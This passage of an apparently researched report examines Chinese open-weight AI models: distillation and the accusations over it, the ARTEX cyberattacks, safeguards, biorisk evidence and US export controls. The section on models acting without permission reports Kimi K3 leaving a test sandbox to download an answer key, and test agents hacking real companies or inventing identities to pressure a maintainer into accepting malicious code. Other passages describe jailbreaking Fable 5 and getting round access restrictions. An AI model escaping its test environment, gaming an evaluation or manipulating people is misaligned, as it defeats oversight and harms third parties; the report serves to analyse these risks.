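Rankings change quickly as companies release new models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but ninth by mid-September, after several American companies released new models. Tom's Hardware later put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 18 points behind the best closed one on that index. That gap is twice as large as in June, partly because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime.

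### How distillation works

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is one way for a developer to catch up. Companies routinely use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. The usual steps are:

1. Write or collect prompts that call for skills the student lacks.
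2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers, with any reasoning it shows.
3. Discard bad answers, for example by running the code they contain.
4. Train the student to give the remaining answers a higher probability.
5. Test the student and write new prompts where it still does badly.

In step 4, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce this number, called the loss:

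loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer. The student uses the prompt and the earlier tokens of that answer to assign a probability p to the teacher's next token. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so it is large when the student assigns the teacher's answer a low probability. If an answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or 1.02. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the loss falls to 0.17.

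An outsider who distils a closed model through hosted access usually gets only the text it generates. A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the model gave to all the tokens it did not choose, which contain more information per example.

Student models learn to produce the kinds of answers they are trained on, including habits such as breaking a problem into steps or checking a tool's output. They don't receive the teacher model's weights or training data, and they learn little about subjects the prompts leave out. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the results were competitive with ChatGPT, but the models had mostly learned its style and had closed little of the gap on tasks their training examples did not cover.

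Imitation can achieve much more with a strong teacher and well-chosen examples. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult maths competition. The same Qwen model reached 47.0 percent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from which attempts succeed. Imitation was therefore both better and cheaper for a model of that size, but DeepSeek had to build R1 first.

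Distillation can also support reinforcement learning. A developer can have the teacher write thousands of practice problems or grade the student's attempts. The student then learns partly from its own successes, so it can in principle outperform the teacher at some tasks.

### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the three companies got round this through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

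| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The accusation is fairly specific, but Anthropic published none of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how it identified the companies.

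Fortune reported that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating corporate law. In its post, Anthropic makes a narrower claim, that they breached its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune also asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method in general, but complains that competitors used false accounts to copy its models without permission.

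None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Tom's Hardware later reported that several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress came from distillation.

Other accusations came before and after Anthropic's. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September three US security agencies, the FBI, NSA and CISA, accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. The agencies' statement gives the companies' claims official support, but the agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them.

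American developers have made distillation harder. Anthropic's measures in February included software that looks for suspicious patterns in requests, stricter checks on new accounts, and sharing information with other companies. Tens of thousands of variations on one request from hundreds of accounts look suspicious, even though each may look ordinary on its own. Anthropic described stronger defences in October. Developers also increasingly hide their models' full reasoning from users, so a student model can't learn from the most useful part of the answer. Tom's Hardware cites a report that this has become a problem for DeepSeek.

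### How much of the catching up distillation explains

Anthropic says that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gives no figure and describes no experiment that would support one. It also has a commercial interest in the claim, which it uses to argue that chip export controls work better than China's progress suggests.

The exchange counts in Anthropic's accusation don't match the ranking of the companies' models. MiniMax accounts for about 79 percent of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent, yet CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested by May. In June, CAISI thought the newly released GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model, but Anthropic had not accused its developer, Z.ai, in February. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's claim. DeepSeek's work with the 32-billion-parameter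 model suggests that a few good examples can matter more than millions of routine ones, and a company could also have copied other American models or escaped detection.

The companies have also done a lot of training themselves. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, to make Kimi K2.5. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Distillation, better training methods or tuning to public benchmarks could each explain part of that efficiency, and the scores are not enough to separate these causes. However much it distilled, Moonshot would still have needed a very large training run of its own.

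Published research helps other developers catch up. OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024 showed that models could improve greatly by reasoning at length before they answer. Competitors then knew what to aim for, even though OpenAI kept the details private. DeepSeek described R1's training in a paper, so other developers could build on the method as well as the weights, and Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3 is useful in the same way. Stronger defences against distillation would not stop developers from learning this way, because they can read the papers without an account at Anthropic or OpenAI.

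Distillation might also explain why open models do less well at some dangerous tasks, as a headline in The Decoder suggested after UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never took full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. K3 did beat GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. Closed developers try to stop their public models from helping with such attacks, so a company that distils those models would collect few good examples. This explanation is plausible but untested.

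Late 2026 could provide a better test. If distillation explains most of the catching up, the lag should grow as closed developers block it. But Chinese developers also lost access to some rented chips that autumn, so either change could lengthen the lag. Researchers could separate the two effects by training the same model with and without a closed model's answers, or by comparing developers that lost access to only the answers or only the chips.

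### How much time a lag gives defenders and regulators

The lag is the time defenders and regulators have before a capability reaches open weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are published. UK AISI describes it as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before others can exploit them using models without safeguards.

Defenders can't use all of that time to prepare. Suppose a closed model comes out with a new hacking skill, and an open model matches it six months later. If evaluators take one month to recognise the danger and software companies then take two more to write the fixes, users have three months left to install them. If the lag were four months, they would have only one. Defenders should plan around an estimate for the particular skill they are worried about rather than the average lag, because an open model may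 catch up much sooner than average. They should also assume that their estimate could be too long.

A developer can give defenders extra time by letting them use a closed model before releasing it more widely. Open developers can give them a little too, by offering hosted access before they publish the weights. Moonshot did this with K3, which gave UK AISI and CAISI time to warn on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights came out, that the model would help with attacks. Four days is long enough for a company to decide to delay a release, but far too short for a government to write new rules.

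The time available also depends on who might misuse the model. Most individuals don't have the servers to run K3. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best closed models within a year. A government worried about a foreign intelligence service should therefore plan around the lag of the largest open models. One worried about lone criminals may have several more months, unless the criminals can rent access to a larger model.

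## What open release does for attackers and for defenders

The more attackers gain from the release of a model's weights, the more urgently defenders need the months that the lag gives them. Attackers already have search engines, ordinary hacking tools and whatever help they can get from closed models, so the useful measure is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could do without it.

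### How the marginal-risk test works

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a version of the test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor names one specific threat, works out how much harm it already causes and how well existing defences cope, and then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. Defenders can use the same model, so a complete calculation also subtracts what they gain:

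net marginal risk = (harm with the release − harm without it) − harm that defenders prevent by using the model

The first term leaves out defenders' use of the model so that it isn't counted twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers break into 100 companies a month with existing tools and would break into 130 with a new open model. If defenders who use the model stop 20 of those break-ins, the net marginal risk is 10 a month. If an equally capable open model is already available, the new release adds almost no risk, because attackers would be at 130 without it.

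This means that each developer in a series can correctly show that its own model adds little harm beyond the previous one. Yet ten releases that each raise harm by 5 percent raise it by 63 percent in total. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn about this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and want developers to review their release thresholds periodically. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in open release.

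Tse and colleagues also want assessors to test the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make from the weights. One skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and post the modified model for people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

Their advice is less convincing where it recommends only light checks for models well below the best closed ones. Kimi K3 is such a model. When UK AISI and CAISI had it attack a simulated company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But in one of its ten attempts it completed the whole attack, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No one was defending the simulated network, so a well-run company would be harder to break into. Still, a model can be far behind the best ones and be dangerous, because the best ones keep improving.

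### Which protections survive publication

| Protection | While the developer hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests | They stay in the file, but its holder can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them on all traffic | Each operator decides whether to run any |
| Monitoring and account bans | The provider can spot abuse and close accounts | Only companies that host the model can do this, and only for their own customers |
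| Later fixes | Every user gets them | Holders may ignore them |
| Hidden marks in AI-generated content | The provider can add them to all output | Users can run the model without them |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | They limit every user | They remain until someone fills them |

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its built-in refusals, though recent open models have often had few to remove. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint UK and US tests, and UK AISI says safeguards hardly impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

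The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Published scores therefore compare an open model that anyone can use with versions of closed models that the public can't get. For an attacker who can't get past the safeguards, the practical gap between open and closed models is smaller than the gap in their scores, and the open model may be more useful on some tasks.

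Optional filters still have some value after publication. They prevent accidents and stop people who don't know how to turn them off.

### The ARTEX attacks

On 17 October 2026 a Chinese-linked espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, an open agent framework for breaking into computer networks. Over the next 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the framework ran mostly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

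The number of victims is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations. It also told the news site CyberScoop that the group had got into about 140, including cases in which it has only moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

The group mostly gained speed. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person hacking by hand enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could enter more than 1,500. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes the company's view that this lets one operator attack more targets at once, with a wider range of techniques. The techniques were familiar. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a file from 2022 containing access keys that the organisation had probably never replaced. A person also remained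 in charge throughout. A Google researcher quoted in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human direction.

ARTEX has also caused harm elsewhere. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that an FBI alert of 13 November mentions attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed personal information on about 67,000 people. The FBI found that attackers' ARTEX installations most often used Chinese models. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common because they were capable, cheap and did little to resist misuse.

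None of this establishes that open weights made the attacks possible. ARTEX connects to models over the internet and can also use closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Vapor Panda may have run DeepSeek on its own machines or bought hosted access. Amazon found that other ARTEX users were stealing access keys and using them to pay for the model that searched for more keys, which suggests that those users had hosted access. If Vapor Panda also used hosted access, its provider could have monitored its requests and closed its account. Releasing the weights would then have mattered mainly because the group could have moved to another company running the same model.

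Price probably helped more. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. UK AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attack on its simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $1,190 with Claude and $17 with DeepSeek. These figures are rough because ARTEX would use a different mix of input and output tokens, but they explain why attackers with many targets want a cheap model. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 also cited the cost of running K3 to explain why it had recorded no attacks with that model by August.

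The framework may also have contributed more to the attacks than the model did. DeepSeek V4 Pro had been available since at least May, but the FBI dates the ARTEX attacks from August, so the attackers seem to have lacked a good free framework until then. TeamT5 says Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Neither comparison shows what the groups would have done without open models.

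ARTEX's developer took the original code down on 8 October because of the misuse. Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days later. Copies and a commercial edition were still circulating in November, when the scanning company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages exposed to the internet.

### Misuse of closed models

Attackers have used closed models in much the same way. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same product to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. During an investigation of about ten days, it banned accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

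The 2025 campaign had far fewer targets than Vapor Panda's, but the difference doesn't measure the benefit of Anthropic's controls, because the campaigns took place a year apart and used different frameworks and models. Anthropic's account shows that a provider can notice and interrupt an attack, though only after the attackers have got into some of their targets.

Chinese hackers also still use closed models. The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* describes a company that sells hacking software and consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The security firm Deepwatch found a campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan that used DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan and Claude Code to carry out commands. If those attackers had lost either the open model or the closed product, they would have had to replace it, and several replacements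 were available.

TeamT5's chief analyst says that hackers want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to get past. This is the most direct evidence that safeguards make attackers spend more time and effort, and DeepSeek is attractive partly because it saves them both. An estimate of a new open model's marginal risk should therefore compare the help it gives attackers with the help they already get from closed models, after allowing for the effort of getting past the safeguards.

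### Models that act without permission

In August 2026 Kimi K3 left a test environment and reached the open internet. The security firm Frontier Security ran the test using software that the UK AI Security Institute publishes, although press reports, including one by Ding and Anderson for Bloomberg, describe the environment as the institute's. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake had left outside connections open. K3 detected that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the answers to the test and read off the solution. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, the institute replied that users of its software are responsible for how they set it up.

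Frontier's chief executive argued that the episode makes K3 "a very good hacking model", because K3 lacks the restraint to refuse a shortcut. That doesn't follow, since downloading an answer key through an open connection takes little skill. The UK and US tests are much better evidence of what K3 can do in an attack.

Closed models did worse things that summer. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from tests and hacked real companies. Separately, UK AISI found that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber safeguards switched off, took the other 2. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

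These incidents are hard to compare with K3's because the American models were either unreleased or running with reduced safeguards. The incidents do show that keeping weights private doesn't prevent a model from attacking strangers during its developer's own tests. However, the developer of a private model can shut it down afterwards, while nobody can shut down every copy of K3. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and the incidents of 2026 have so far given little reason to disagree.

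### What defenders gain

A hospital investigating a cyberattack may need to analyse records containing passwords and patients' names. With an open-weight model, it can do this on its own machines, without sending the records to a foreign provider. Its engineers can also fine-tune the model on their own systems. No provider will refuse their requests for looking like an attack, which matters because safeguards on hosted models often can't distinguish a defender studying malicious code from the person who wrote it.

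Small organisations may also be able to afford to use open models to find software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with examples of serious flaws the model had found in widely used software, and gave only selected organisations access, for defensive work. Aisle, which sells AI tools for finding such flaws, then tried small, inexpensive open models on some of the same code. All eight models it tested recognised the flaw that Anthropic had featured most prominently, which was in the FreeBSD operating system.

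But Aisle gave the models the function containing the flaw, sometimes with a hint about what to look for, while Mythos had to search whole programs. Vidoc, another security firm, also reproduced several of Mythos's findings. It used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are closed models available to the public, so its result is weak evidence about open weights.

Finding a flaw is harder than recognising one, mostly because of false alarms. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed, and a model flags 90 percent of the flawed ones and 5 percent of the sound ones (these numbers are invented). The model will catch 9 of the flawed functions whether it is given only those 10 or the whole program. On the whole program, though, it will also raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 560 will be real.

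A good agent framework can reduce the number of false alarms by testing each alarm automatically, for example by trying to make the program crash. A cheap model also makes it affordable to check every function. Aisle, which sells such a system, argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. This is plausible despite Aisle's commercial interest, since frameworks make a large difference to some other tasks. But attackers can build the same system around the same weights.

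For now, open models probably help defenders somewhat more in this area. Both sides benefit from finding a flaw, but attackers also have to turn it into a working attack, and in the joint test of that skill K3 never took full control of the target program. Defenders keep that advantage only if they install the fixes. In the Greek case the attackers relied on old keys, so the defenders would have been helped by replacing the keys, which needs no AI, and not by better flaw-finding.

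Open models may well make an organisation with competent security staff safer, but one that leaves old access keys active for four years gets little benefit from them and faces attackers who can now probe many more systems. No one has measured the net effect across a whole country, though it is probably worse in countries with few security specialists.

### The evidence on biology

Researchers can count cyberattacks, but attempts to make biological weapons are rare and could be catastrophic, so assessors have to rely on experiments and tests of knowledge. Defenders also benefit more slowly in biology, because a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing, while a software company can distribute a fix in days.

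In the best experiment, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices in mid-2025 and randomly assigned them to work with internet access alone or with internet access and language models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

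So few participants finished that the trial can't exclude a sizeable effect in either direction. A rough calculation gives a 95 percent range from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, so AI could nearly double the success rate. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

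The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about people who already have laboratory training, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. It also did not compare open models with closed ones, so it covers only part of the marginal-risk test.

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The training improved the model's performance, especially in biology, but on average it still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add some biological risk without significantly advancing what the best models could do.

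This test was much more demanding than checking whether the model refuses, and other developers could copy it. But the comparison with o3 understates the risk of open release, because people who ask o3 for dangerous help face refusals, monitoring and account bans that people running gpt-oss themselves do not. An open model can therefore give an attacker more usable help than a closed model that scores higher.

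*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) tested a later open model, which Moonshot had published without a safety evaluation. K2.5 performed similarly to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on dual-use questions, whose answers could serve research or weapons, but it refused far fewer requests related to weapons. This suggests that the gap in knowledge between open and closed models had become small by 2026. Hong and colleagues tried to measure whether such knowledge gets a novice through the laboratory work, but their result may no longer hold for newer models. The case for caution is stronger in biology than in hacking, even though the evidence of actual harm is weaker, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people and defenders would need months to respond.

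### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Because anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals, developers have looked for protections that are harder to undo. The most promising is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data automatically filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats.

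The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects, and the filtering used less than 1 percent of the training run's total computing. In 2025, Anthropic tried a similar filter for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reduced a model's margin above random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 percent, with no significant effect on ordinary tests.

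Filtering works well and adds little expense, but it has to happen before training, so a developer that skips it can't add it to a finished model without repeating the most expensive part of the work. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question. This weakness matters more for an agent that can search the web than for a chatbot running offline. K3 is about 400 times larger than the models in the experiment, and larger models may be better at working out what the filter removed.

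Filtering has also worked less well in a model trained on genetic sequences instead of text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, whose developers had left some viruses out of the training data for safety. The study found that the filtering did not always resist tampering and might not stop the model from learning to predict how harmful a virus is. Evo 2 probably learns general patterns from related organisms that remain in the data. It is only one model, so filtering may work better in others.

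The drawback is likely to be greater in hacking, because a model that doesn't understand attacks is less useful for stopping them. Several Chinese developers still reduced their models' offensive ability before releasing them in autumn 2026. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method eliminates the risk.

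### Giving defenders the model first

Developers can also give defenders a model before anyone else gets it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled conditions, then a wider group got hosted access, and Z.ai published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Ding and Anderson report that the company also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before the weights came out. The number of those flaws that were fixed before the release would be the best measure of whether the delay worked, but it is not public.

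Anthropic went further and kept Mythos Preview out of general release. Its chosen partners have a head start until an open model catches up, which took four to seven months on recent hacking tests. Z.ai could give its partners a head start only for as long as it was willing to delay its release, and a developer in a competitive market loses customers while it waits.

A longer delay also makes people who would use the model for ordinary work wait longer, and it does little about weaknesses unrelated to software flaws. Vapor Panda's Greek victim would still have been vulnerable to anyone with its 2022 keys, even if it had had early access to every model on the market.

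How much early access helps defenders also depends on who gets it. Developers tend to give it to large software companies and security firms, because one fix by a company such as Microsoft protects millions of users. A freight company in Nairobi benefits from that fix if it installs the update. But if its shipment database runs on software that a local contractor wrote, nobody with early access is likely to have checked that software, and the company gets the model on the same day as its attackers.

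## What US export controls can and cannot reach

A government that wants to keep a model from people abroad has to restrict something they still depend on a supplier for. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls could apply to the weights themselves, hosted access, or the chips that train and run models. US rules do not restrict published weights. The government controlled hosted access to two models for 18 days in June 2026, and it has restricted chips since October 2022.

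### Why published weights fall outside the rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The regulations do not apply to most technology or software that is already public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified material counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough to meet that test.

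A developer that puts a model on Hugging Face for anyone to download and share needs no export licence. If the weights were on the government's control list, the developer would need a licence to send them privately to a foreign customer but could still publish them without one. The distinction makes sense because export controls are meant to deny something to particular people, and nobody can deny them a file that is free online.

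The exclusion also matters for foreign models, because US export rules can apply to foreign software while it is in the United States. When the Nairobi company's engineer downloads Kimi K3 from Hugging Face to a computer in Malaysia, the exclusion keeps that transfer outside the rules. A model might not qualify if its licence forbade redistribution, but Moonshot's terms for K3 allow it.

Commerce could narrow the exclusion by changing the regulation. The regulation already has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a computer-controlled machine make a gun, which stay controlled even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for powerful models would raise free-speech questions. Developers would also have to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access, according to a Just Security article on software export bans.

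Such an exception would mainly bind American developers. It could not recall copies already in circulation or stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from publishing on a server in China. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States probably would not slow China and would send users elsewhere to Chinese models. Washington can pressure companies that host or use foreign models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Sanctions could make a Chinese model harder to use in business, but they would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

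### The January 2025 rule on closed models

The US government first tried to control model weights directly in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would need a licence to send such weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 close partner countries that met certain conditions.

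The rule was mostly meant to prevent the theft of model weights. American companies may need to store their models in foreign data centres to serve customers there quickly, and BIS worried that a thief could copy the weights and immediately send them anywhere. It therefore set security conditions for storing them abroad.

BIS exempted open-weight models and described the exemption as consistent with its general practice. It cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce agency, which had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. BIS also said it wanted to address "only the starkest risks" at the frontier and leave most AI technology alone. The exemption makes sense in a rule against theft, since nobody needs to steal a model that anyone can download. But it also let developers avoid the licence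 requirement by publishing their models' weights.

The threshold would have missed some very capable closed models too. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about two-thirds of the threshold amount of computation, and training Kimi K2.5 took less than 6 percent. A fixed amount of training computation becomes a worse guide to what a model can do as developers learn to train more efficiently. China's draft controls also use thresholds, so they have the same problem.

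The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in its May 2026 decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that Commerce had not completed the steps needed to rescind the rule, although many accounts say it did so in May 2025. ECCN 4E091 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, but Commerce was acting as if it had been removed. GAO also concluded that Commerce should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress. The law firm Miller & Chevalier still described the rule as not formally rescinded in its mid-2026 review.

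Even if fully enforced, ECCN 4E091 would not have stopped foreigners from using American models. BIS wrote that the rule imposed no new restrictions on apps and APIs. It presented continued worldwide access through them as one of the rule's benefits, but Commerce tried to control that access seventeen months later.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking and limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defensive work.

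At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by NewsTimes (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

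The letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. It covered people inside the United States through the idea of a deemed export. If an American company gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, for example, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Lutnick's letter applied the same idea to the use of a hosted model, with no exception for Anthropic's own foreign employees.

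The letter's terms allowed US citizens to keep using both models. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company had to disable both for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic later explained that it could not reliably check nationality in real time. A provider can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but not their citizenship. A control on foreigners therefore also cut off every American user. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

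The ban affected fewer engineers than Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest. They object that it shut most of the engineers at American AI companies out of their own best models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. But many foreign-born engineers are citizens or lawful residents, whom the letter did not cover, and the letter applied only to Anthropic. The restrictions could still have seriously disrupted Anthropic's research if they had lasted.

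### The government's reasons and Anthropic's account

Lutnick wrote in a letter that the Anthropic models might end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn based on the letter. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials described their evidence only verbally.

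The immediate cause seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses them.

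Anthropic thought the government had badly overreacted. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so if Anthropic is right, the order restricted an American service over a capability that people in China or Russia could already get by downloading a model. In a letter on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models have the same capability and whether Commerce tested all models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

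The government's worry was still reasonable. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. An official who learns that someone has got past those safeguards can't know immediately how much further the method will go. But that uncertainty is a reason to test the method quickly before cutting off access for the whole world. Reuters also quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

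Anthropic's evidence has limits too, because the company ran the comparisons itself and had a strong commercial reason to get its models back. Anthropic says CAISI tested the original and revised safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

Earlier in 2026 the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some observers may therefore suspect a political motive, but that dispute can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI accepted limits in the same month. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of government-approved partners.

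### How the controls ended

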